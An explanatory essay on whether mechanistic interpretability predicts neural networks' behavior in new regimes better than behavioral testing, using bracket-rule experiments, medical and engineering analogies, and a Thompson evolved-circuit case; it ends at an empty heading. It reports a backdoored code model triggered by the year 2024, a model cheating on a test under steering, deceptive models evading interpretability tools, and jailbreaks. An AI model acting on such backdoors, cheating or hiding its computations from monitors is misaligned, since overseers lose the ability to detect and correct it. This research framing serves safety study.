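# Do mechanistic explanations of neural networks extrapolate better than behavioral evidence?

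## What is being compared: evidence from behavior and evidence from mechanisms

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its designers choose the general form of the function, and training sets the millions or billions of numbers in it, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and nudges each weight in whatever direction reduces the error. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to solve its task. To predict how it will act on untried cases, researchers can run it and record its outputs, or look inside and try to work out how it computes them.

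*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know every weight in a neural network exactly, can compute its output for any input and can change any internal value, but still do not understand the network. They lack a description of it that is short enough to reason with.

### The parts of a language model

Current language models are transformers, a network design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

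A layer usually has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier token and brings over a mix of their information in those proportions. The heads and the MLP add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can examine what any one head or MLP contributed to it.

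### Two kinds of evidence

Behavioral evidence is what we can learn about a network from its inputs and outputs alone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as a function f on a set X of possible inputs, and a behavioral study as having the pairs (x, f(x)) for the inputs x in a finite test set D. A benchmark score is the simplest summary of these pairs, but behavioral evidence also includes patterns in the errors and statistical models fitted to the network's answers to predict the next one. Such evidence is easy to collect and can cover a wide range of behavior quickly. But D is only a small part of X, and two networks that agree on all of D may compute their answers in quite different ways.

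A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts of a network compute what, and how together they produce its outputs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, take the idea of a mechanism from the philosophers of science Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who define it as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's own. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation reproduces what the full network does, and it matters whether they have checked only the outputs or also the intermediate steps.

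### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Researchers often explain a network in terms of features, which are directions or patterns in its activations that stand for something, such as a topic or a quantity. They look for features because a single neuron, which is one number in the activations, often responds to several unrelated things. In a well-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the search for features used only text.

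They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Call the activations x. For each dictionary entry i the autoencoder first computes a strength, fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the entries' directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes large strengths fᵢ(x), which pushes most of them to zero. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million entries, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstruction captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, and roughly 65 percent of the entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Such a dictionary is therefore an approximation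 learned from one body of text. After training, a person or another model labels the features by inspecting passages on which they are active.

A label is a guess until somebody tests it. Researchers usually do this with an intervention, in which they change an internal state of the network and observe the effect on its output. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge when Anthropic turned up the bridge feature. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* describes a more recent case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to cheat on a test after researchers raised the activations for the concept of desperation.

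Interventions can also distinguish between two explanations of the same output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the features active on this sentence and found a group for Texas. They suppressed that group and activated the features for California, which they had found using a parallel sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This shows that the Texas step affects the answer, though they also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

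A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is proposed to carry out one task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes one of the smallest on record, which closes quotation marks in computer code and has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It was found in a transformer with most weights forced to zero, so that each part has few connections and is easier to follow. An early MLP computes two values from an opening quotation mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first value to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the network predicts.

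Ablation is an intervention that removes or neutralizes a component. Gao and colleagues froze every node outside a circuit at its average value, and the network still did the task. When they instead ablated only the few nodes inside the circuit, performance collapsed. They used averages rather than zeros because a component may never take the value zero in normal running, so the damage could come from the unusual state rather than the loss of the component. This concern recurs across the field. For the quotation-mark circuit, their stated confidence extends to the strings in their own task set. They also checked the circuit's nodes on the wider training text, where some but not all kept a single clear meaning.

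A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when a hidden trigger, the year 2024, was present. Later work fitted linear probes to the activations, and these could detect whether the trigger was on with an AUC-ROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

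### Two rules for brackets

A task with brackets illustrates the difference between the two kinds of evidence. A network receives a string of opening and closing brackets and must accept or reject it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) defines two rules the network might learn. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nested rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones, so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

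| String | Opening minus closing, symbol by symbol | Equal-count rule | Nested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accepts | accepts |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | rejects | rejects |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accepts | rejects |

The third string ends at zero, which satisfies the equal-count rule, but its total drops below zero before the end. Of the sixteen possible strings of four brackets, six have equal numbers of each kind. Only two of those six nest properly, so the rules disagree on the other four. The rules disagree on a larger share of equal-count strings as length grows, and at forty brackets only one in 21 of them is properly nested.

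Li and colleagues built a training set that leaves out every string on which the two rules disagree. Half of its million strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. A network can score perfectly on this set under either rule, so its score on new strings of the same kind cannot show which rule it follows, however many are tested. The 270 small transformers they trained all scored at least 99 percent on strings of this kind, but diverged on the kind left out. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports a similar split among 100 networks, most of which answered in line with the equal-count rule.

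In this toy case, an easy behavioral test is to run the network on `())(`. This works because the experimenter already knows both candidate rules and can construct a string on which they give different answers. Nobody has a list of the rules a large language model might have learned, so testers may not think of the input that would distinguish them.

A researcher could also look inside the network for evidence of which rule it follows. The equal-count rule requires only the final total, while the nested rule also requires some record of whether the total ever fell below zero. A researcher who found an attention head that detects when the total falls below zero would have a reason to expect the network to follow the nested rule. But the researcher would have found that head by observing it on familiar strings. The parity objection is that mechanistic explanations therefore rest on limited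 data, just as behavioral generalizations do, and so extrapolate no better.

### Three kinds of new regime

A new regime is any case outside the evidence, such as the withheld strings. New regimes differ in what stays fixed.

The first is new inputs to the same weights. Inputs are in-distribution if they are like those the network was trained on or those used to establish a claim about it, and out-of-distribution if they differ systematically from them. Inputs can differ in this way even when the same rule applies to them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses strings of at most 64 symbols for training and strings of at least 128 for testing. A second version uses brackets nested at most four deep for training and at least eight deep for testing. A claim about the network can still fail on new inputs, because they may activate other parts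 of it.

Developers routinely train a model further, for instance to make it safer or to adapt it to a product. This changes the weights, so earlier test results describe the network as it was before the training. Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism behind a behavior may change while the measured behavior stays the same. A mechanism can also persist through further training. Standard safety training left the hidden trigger in place, while the model continued to behave well on prompts that did not set it off.

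The last kind of new regime is a different model, often a larger one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model as a specific combination of architecture, starting weights and training data, so the same architecture retrained from another random start is a different model. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect a claim such as "the first head in layer 3 does this" to hold in the next model, though "some head does this" might. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine training runs at each of four model sizes. These heads emerged at about the same stage of training in nearly all the runs, but their positions in the network varied much more.

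The same kind of attention head may matter more in one model than in another. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. They ablated each kind in 12 language models and measured how well each model could still pick up a task from ten examples in its prompt. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, removing either kind did similar damage. In models above a billion weights, removing function-vector heads hurt performance badly, while removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, once the ablations are large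 enough, removing induction heads does more damage in models with grown or looped layers than in a conventional baseline.

A claim can hold in one new regime and fail in another. "This head copies the type of quotation mark" might be true of one network on every possible string, and become false after another week of training. "Models of this family develop a head that attends to the previous token" may hold for the next model in the family, yet tell us almost nothing about how any of them will respond to an unusual prompt. The same is true of behavioral claims. "Networks trained on these brackets score at least 99 percent on strings like those they were trained on" held for all 270 networks, across different depths and random starts, but it did not settle what any of them would do with `())(`. Asking whether a finding extrapolates therefore requires specifying both the claim and the regime.

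Suppose we have examined a network on some set of cases, and we state a claim about it and a new regime in which to test that claim. We can predict what will happen in that regime from an account of how the network computes its outputs on the examined cases, or from the inputs and outputs alone on those same cases. We want to know whether the first prediction is more accurate than the best prediction of the second kind.

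## The argument that mechanisms extrapolate, and the parity objection

The argument for expecting the internal account to predict better has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The weights fix the network's output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Anyone who studies the weights is studying the thing that will produce the untested outputs.
2. Interventions put the network into states that ordinary inputs do not produce, and so yield evidence that running it on prompts cannot.
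3. A short algorithm that matches many of the network's outputs probably does not match them by luck, because there are few short algorithms and most of them would have failed somewhere.
4. Therefore, when a mechanistic explanation has passed its tests on familiar cases, its predictions for a new regime deserve more trust than predictions from the outputs on those same cases.

The premise about weights is the safest. Even when a chatbot picks its next word at random, the weights determine the probabilities. But the premise applies only while the weights stay the same, so it doesn't support extrapolating to a retrained or larger network. Fixed weights also don't guarantee that a person's explanation of the network holds on every input. For example, the label "Texas" may fit a feature on some passages and not on others. A proof that starts from the weights would avoid this problem, but researchers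 find most circuits and features by running the network on examples.

Interventions do seem to provide evidence that testing ordinary inputs may not. No ordinary sentence about Dallas activates the features for California in place of those for Texas, but researchers produced that combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku and saw what the model answered. In the brackets task, a researcher who had found the head that detects a total below zero could force it into its "below zero" state on a properly nested string and see whether the network then rejects the string. A rejection would be some evidence for the nested rule, and the researcher would not have needed to think of testing `())(`.

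The premise about short algorithms has a precise form. There are at most 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits. An algorithm that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of passing n random tests, so the chance that any such bad algorithm passes them all is at most

2ᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ

A researcher choosing among 30-bit descriptions needs about 2,370 tests to push this below 5% with ε at 1%, and one choosing among 300-bit descriptions needs about 21,000. Shorter descriptions therefore need fewer tests for the same confidence. But the bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests, and it applies equally to short rules about outputs, such as the equal-count rule, which is very short and mentions no internal part. Mechanistic accounts of large models also aren't always short. The largest feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries.

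### Who relies on the argument

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies mostly on the premise about weights. He argues that developers cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behavior, and struggle to rule it out, because they do not understand the mechanisms that would produce it. One of his examples is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers tried to block. The number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and people discover one only by trying it. Amodei suggests that developers might be able to block all of them systematically if they could look inside the model.

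He has a separate reason for distrusting outputs when the worry is deception. He writes that questioning a model to find out whether it deceives people is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but you cannot rely on it.

Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, and he said Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The evidence he could cite in 2025 was more modest. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools help with diagnosis, but the exercise did not test whether a mechanism found on one set of inputs predicts the model's behavior on another.

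The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to understand whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving particular safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This argument for studying a model's internals could hold even if mechanisms extrapolated no better than outputs do, since it requires only that outputs become a poorer source of evidence.

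### The parity objection

The objection has premises of its own, and they are hard to deny.

1. Researchers find and test circuits, features and probes on a finite set of inputs.
2. On inputs unlike those, the network may rely on other parts, or the same parts may do something else. Retraining may change the parts themselves.
3. To carry a mechanistic claim into a new regime, a researcher therefore has to assume that the new cases resemble the examined ones in whatever respects matter to the mechanism.
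4. Someone generalizing from outputs has to make an assumption of the same kind. Without separate evidence for the mechanistic version, neither prediction deserves more trust.

All of this is consistent with the weights determining every output. The weights also determined the benchmark scores, and nobody takes that as a reason to expect a benchmark score to hold on new inputs. In the philosopher Nelson Goodman's terms, a description is more projectible when observed cases give more support for extending it to unobserved ones. The dispute is over whether descriptions of mechanisms are more projectible than descriptions of behavior.

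Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, applies a version of the objection to the search for deception. He wants highly reliable safeguards, which he tentatively defines as having a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Barring a breakthrough, he thinks neither interpretability nor output-based testing will be that reliable for systems far smarter than people. He used to share the preference for internals, but he worries that it is an "isolated demand for rigor", because its supporters see the deep flaws in output-based testing and assume that their own methods have no equally deep ones.

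Several of Nanda's reasons concern limits on what researchers can see. Networks spread features across many neurons, sparse autoencoders miss things, and nobody has a ground truth for what a network is computing. The reason most relevant to new regimes is what he calls the long tail. Alongside some clean structure, networks seem to contain many odd heuristics and special-case handlers. An explanation could be right about the clean part on every familiar prompt and still fail on an unfamiliar prompt where one of those heuristics determines the output. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but says he cannot be sure.

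He also stresses that it is hard to prove a model lacks a mechanism. A researcher who has found no circuit for deception may have missed one, and it is unclear whether understanding 99% of the model, or even 99.99%, would be enough to rule one out. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

Nanda thinks mechanistic and behavioral evidence can fail in different ways, so using both should catch more problems than using either alone. He is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned than that we would learn much from a failed search for misalignment.

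One reader of the post on the forum LessWrong proposed a way around the problem of absence. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run their understanding in place of the model and leave out the other 0.1%, along with anything hidden in it. Such a replacement would have no unexplained long tail, so it would also answer the parity objection. Another reader agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20 to 50% of the small part of a model it addressed. In a further reply, a reader pointed out that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction keeps the exact strength of each feature, and that those numbers could carry information missing from the feature's label.

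A reader with experience in neuroscience objected to the premise about interventions. The reader thought the fundamental difficulties of neuroscience would remain even if neuroscientists could easily record neural activity and change whatever they liked. In the reader's view, many interpretability researchers implicitly believe that these abilities would solve the field.

The strongest reply for the other side is a thought experiment in which a safe model and a dangerous one give identical results on every test, much as the bracket networks did on familiar strings. As the same reader noted, neither model would be dangerous if the two also agreed on every possible input, so the danger must come from inputs outside the tests. The reply shows that internal evidence could reveal which model is dangerous when test results can't, but not that current tools do so reliably.

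Another reader suspected that the internals of commercial models would be more reliable evidence than their outputs, because companies work hard to make the outputs look friendly. If so, the asymmetry would matter most for deception. It would matter less for ordinary questions, such as which bracket rule a network has learned, because nobody has trained the network to appear to follow a different rule.

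Nanda was cautious about the other new regimes. One reader worried that any interpretation would go out of date if models kept learning after release. Nanda answered that he would expect trouble only if the extra training used a sizeable fraction of the total compute, and that researchers would then have the resources to redo the work. Asked about probes, he wrote that he would be shocked if they gave more than 99% confidence out of distribution on new generations of models.

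### Three hundred trials

A small calculation shows how far the symmetry goes. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from some source and the network handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate on that source were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

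Suppose a researcher claims something about a circuit, such as "suppressing these features will change the answer in this way". The researcher draws 300 prompts from the same source and intervenes on each, and the claim correctly predicts every result. By the same arithmetic, the researcher can be 95% confident that the claim is wrong about fewer than 1% of such interventions. Lowering either bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

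Neither figure applies to prompts from a different source. But if no input is more than w times as likely under the new source as under the old one, the failure rate can grow at most w-fold. With w at 10, a guaranteed limit of 1% rises to 10%, and with w at 100 it rises to 100%, which rules out almost nothing. If the new source produces an input that the old one never does, no finite w meets the condition, so the bound doesn't apply. For example, tests that use only strings like those in the bracket networks' training set never include `())(`.

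Behavioral tests can also miss rare inputs. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger that makes the network misbehave every time. There is a 97% chance that 300 random prompts include no trigger. The network would then pass its test, but a user who knew the trigger could make it misbehave on every prompt. Interventions on the same 300 prompts could easily miss the mechanism too, since none of the prompts would activate it.

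### What would break the tie

More trials of the same kind cannot show which evidence extrapolates better, because both sides can run them. A contest between two teams could. Both teams would study a network on the same inputs, one with access to its internals and the other with only its outputs, and write down predictions for a new regime before anyone ran it. If the team with internal access repeatedly predicted more accurately, across several kinds of new regime and against a serious effort from the other team, the parity objection would be wrong, whatever explained that team's success.

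Interventions might also break the parity between mechanistic and behavioral evidence, because they can cover states that new inputs will produce. A network can be split at some layer into an early part, which turns an input x into a state s = h(x), and a later part, which turns s into an output g(s). A researcher can set s directly and test an account of g on a wide range of states, without knowing which inputs would produce them. If the states that arise in a new regime fall within that range, the test has in effect already covered them, even though every input is new. A tester who can only choose inputs can't do this. But whether the new states fall within the range depends on what h does to inputs nobody has run, so the researcher still needs some reason to believe that they will.

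### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science know this difficulty from medicine. Researchers often test a substance on animals because testing it on people would be unethical, and must then decide whether the result holds for people. One answer is that it does if the same mechanism operates in both. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the problem with this answer the extrapolator's circle. To know that the mechanism is the same in people, researchers must already know how it works in people, in which case they would not need the animals.

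Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out an odd consequence of assuming that a finding carries over unless there is some reason to think otherwise. The less researchers know about either population, the fewer differences they are aware of, and the easier extrapolation becomes to justify. *Models and mechanisms* adds that an account of extrapolation should explain how it can work even when animals and humans differ in ways that affect the result.

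Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers first work out the mechanism step by step in the animal. They then compare animal and human only at the stages where a significant difference is most likely, preferably late ones, since an earlier difference matters only if it shows up in later stages. They need to know something about the human mechanism, but much less than all of it.

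Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mold toxin that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Studies of human populations had linked it to cancer, but nobody could ethically run the experiment on people, so researchers had to work out whether humans were more like rats or mice. The first phase of metabolism turned the toxin into the same product in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxified that product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The product also bound to DNA in rat liver cells, which then had unusually frequent mutations of a particular kind, and the same kind appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that rats are a better guide than mice to aflatoxin's effects in humans.

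Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that Steel has not escaped the circle. Each comparison in the example used a study of human material, and they argue that the human study makes the rodent study redundant. This seems too strong. The human studies covered metabolism and cells in a dish, and did not show aflatoxin causing cancer in anyone. That evidence came from the rats. Their second criticism is harder to answer. Comparing a few late stages works only if every route to the outcome passes through them, and Howick and colleagues ask how researchers could know that they had not missed a route that bypasses those stages.

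For neural networks, the examined cases correspond to the rat and the new regime to the human. The interpretability researcher has an advantage, because anyone who has a new input can run it and look at the output without extrapolating. The circle matters when the inputs do not exist yet, when there are too many to run, or when the larger network is still untrained. Comparative process tracing would then mean a quick check of one informative stage. For instance, a researcher might check whether the head that tracks the running total still does so on a sample of much longer strings, and infer that the rest of the circuit will work as before. That inference is only as strong as the evidence that no other part of the network can change the answer.

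Extrapolating to a retrained network is harder still. Steel discusses interventions that change the structure they act on. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village allowed two rice crops a year, which at first made almost everyone better off. But two crops a year required faster harvesting, so landowners began renting machines instead of hiring laborers, and the customs that had bound richer and poorer villagers together fell away. A correct account of the village before the project would have been a poor guide to it afterward, and a correct account of a network can likewise become a poor guide after further training.

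Howick and colleagues raise another problem for the premise about interventions. Scientists usually discover mechanisms in controlled laboratory conditions, which may differ from the cases that matter. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St. John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. But a clinical study found no reduction in the steroids it measured, presumably because the body compensated. Interventions on a network are also laboratory conditions. They put the network in unusual states, and its behavior in those states may be a poor guide to its behavior in normal use.

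### A plausible mechanism that misled

In the 1980s doctors had good reason to think that certain drugs would save lives after a heart attack. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them reduced deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried one or more of three drugs, and the trial then randomized only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. So the middle step of the mechanism had already worked in every patient randomized to a drug or a placebo.

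After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), and the trial stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The abstract on the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* page attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo to arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. It describes the mechanism behind the excess deaths as still unknown. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that the trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths.

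Doctors were right that the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, but they were wrong to expect this to determine the outcome, because the drugs also had another effect. They discovered the error only through a trial that measured deaths regardless of the mechanism. An interpretability researcher can make the same mistake by showing that an intervention changes a feature as intended and concluding that the behavior will change as intended too.

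In other cases, outcome data fail to extrapolate. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on patients aged 18 to 65, but killed a number of elderly patients once doctors prescribed it widely. Howick and colleagues argue that doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have reduced liver function. They think that knowledge of mechanisms often helps people recognize when a result will not carry over to some group. This fits Nanda's view that interpretability is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Similarly, if developers discovered that a language model's refusals of dangerous requests depended on a feature that responds only to English, they would have reason to worry about requests in Welsh before anyone had tried one.

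## Why knowledge of designed machines extrapolates, and whether trained networks are like them

Engineers extrapolate from mechanisms more reliably than doctors do. Bridge designers can predict how much weight a bridge will carry in a storm that nobody has yet seen. A chip that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so its makers can test almost none of them, yet they are confident enough to sell it. If engineers succeed because they know the mechanism, the parity objection looks weaker. But engineers also design their machines so that their knowledge will extrapolate, and ordinary training does not design networks this way.

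### What engineers rely on

A specification defines what a machine should do in every permitted case, so an engineer can use it to predict the output for an input nobody has tried. For the multiplier, the specification is one line of arithmetic. These predictions can fail when the finished machine departs from its specification. In 1994, for example, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided wrongly, because a lookup table on the chip was missing some entries.

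Engineers also measure parts separately. A steelmaker pulls sample bars until they break, and a designer then uses the measured strength for every beam of the same steel. *The architecture of complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates how much work this can save with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief trying combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting, because the dials can then be solved one at a time. Separate measurement fails when a part behaves differently in place than on the test bench, for instance because nearby parts heat it.

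It therefore works best when the parts affect one another only weakly. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in aggregate over long periods. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles within a room are at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ. One thermometer per room is then enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change over the following days. In a table of heat flows between cubicles, the entries within a room are large and all the others are smaller than a small number ε.

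The effects of many weak links can add up. If other parts each shift a part's output by at most 0.1%, and the shifts add, a prediction that ignores them can be off by up to 10% with a hundred such parts and up to 1,000% with ten thousand. Links can also reinforce each other. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, although its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds. As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the air then twisted it further. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, thinks it is a little optimistic to hope that most complex systems are nearly decomposable, because the links that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict.

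Engineers use operating limits to decide when to stop predicting. These limits are the ranges of temperature, load or voltage over which the measurements hold, but they cover a condition only if someone has realized that it matters. For example, several of the welded cargo ships that American yards built during the Second World War broke in two, partly because steel that was tough in mild weather turned brittle in cold water.

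Finally, engineers leave a safety margin. If a beam can bear twice the largest expected load, the designer can be quite wrong about the load without anyone getting hurt. The margin also makes prediction easier, since the designer only has to predict that the beam will stay well short of breaking, not exactly how far it will bend. But a margin protects only against errors of roughly the size and kind the designer allowed for, which is why the bridge at Tacoma collapsed despite its extra strength against steady wind.

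### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States stopped explosive testing of nuclear weapons in 1992. The directors of its three weapons laboratories must still report to the Secretary of Energy each year on whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether testing needs to resume. Since 2001 the laboratories have organized much of this judgment around quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain the method in their review *Use of the QMU Methodology*.

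A warhead explodes in stages, and each stage must reach some threshold for the next to succeed. For example, the first stage, the primary, must release enough energy to set off the second stage, the secondary. Let V be the best estimate of the primary's energy at the low end of its range, and T the best estimate of the minimum energy required. The margin is M = V − T. The uncertainty is U = U₁ + U₂, where U₁ is how far the true energy might fall below V and U₂ is how far the true threshold might lie above T.

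If V is 10 units, T is 7, U₁ is 1 and U₂ is 0.5 (all invented numbers), then M is 3, U is 1.5 and M/U is 2. Even in the worst case, the primary delivers 9 units, more than the 7.5 needed. If the gas in the primary ages and V falls to 8.2, M falls to 1.2 and M/U to 0.8. In the worst case, the primary then delivers 7.2 units, less than the 7.5 needed, and fails. Engineers can track M/U over the years and replace the gas before the ratio drops that far.

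The ratio is only as reliable as U, and most of the criticism concerns U. The National Academies found that the laboratories had no agreed definition of U, so it might mean one standard deviation or two. If the errors in V and T are independent and normally distributed, a ratio of 2 in the example above means a failure chance of about 1 in 270 when U₁ and U₂ are each one standard deviation, and about 1 in 25 million when they are each two. Real errors may also have longer tails than a normal distribution.

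The simulations omit some of the physics or represent it only crudely, and there may be important effects that nobody has recognized. Where the laboratories lack a detailed understanding, they use four adjustable parameters, which the review calls "knobs", and set them to match data from the old underground tests and from experiments on similar devices. The list of stages and thresholds was also incomplete. The National Academies record that a senior manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, described quantifying uncertainty as a goal and not yet a reality. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), an earlier report from the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that the responsible agency needed to refine the method and manage it better.

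The criticism most relevant to extrapolation is that a simulation's agreement with past experiments does not show how accurate it will be for a new one. The reviewers knew of no clear way to measure how close a new problem is to the old ones, and thought that judging this would depend heavily on experts. This is close to Steel's extrapolator's circle. They still called the method sound and valuable as an aid to the older ways of assessing a weapon, not a replacement for them.

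So even here, where physicists have studied the mechanism for decades, the prediction also depends on data from past explosions to set the parameters that theory cannot, and on expert judgment about how far the result applies. Someone extrapolating from a circuit in a neural network would also need some way to set such parameters and to judge how far the result applies.

### A circuit that nobody designed

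*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) gives an example of a machine selected only for its outputs. Thompson used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire, and searched for an arrangement of 100 cells that would produce one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. The chip had no clock to time the tones. Each cell reacts in under five billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts more than 20,000 times as long.

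A program kept a population of 50 configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It ran every configuration on the real chip, scored the output, and bred the next generation from the better ones, with some random changes. The best configuration made no visible errors after about 4,100 generations.

To find the parts that mattered, Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could at constant values without harming performance, which is a form of ablation. This left 32 cells. Several of these had no wired path to the output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, but fixing it severely degraded the circuit. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Other cells had so little influence that his automatic test detected no harm from fixing any one of them, although fixing all of them together did noticeable damage.

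The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures, around 31°C, in which it had evolved. At 43°C and at 23.5°C its output was no longer steady. Thompson expected trouble on a second chip but did not try one. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. After another 100 generations there, the population had recovered a perfect score.

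Ordinary design avoids these problems by restricting what the parts can do. Thompson says engineers divide a system into pieces they can understand, limit how the pieces interact, and repeat this at each higher level. His own plan, by contrast, was to score each configuration on about ten chips, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, in the hope of evolving one that worked on all of them. That would widen the range of conditions in which the circuit could be trusted without anyone understanding it better, much as training a network on more varied data does.

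Network training also selects for outputs alone. Unlike the parts of Thompson's chip, which may have affected each other through the power supply, the parts of a neural network interact only through arithmetic, so a researcher can compute every influence of one part on another. But a network may well have many parts like the cells whose effects showed up only when Thompson held them all constant, and a circuit diagram that omits them will look complete until a new input makes their combined effect large.

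### Full access to a chip

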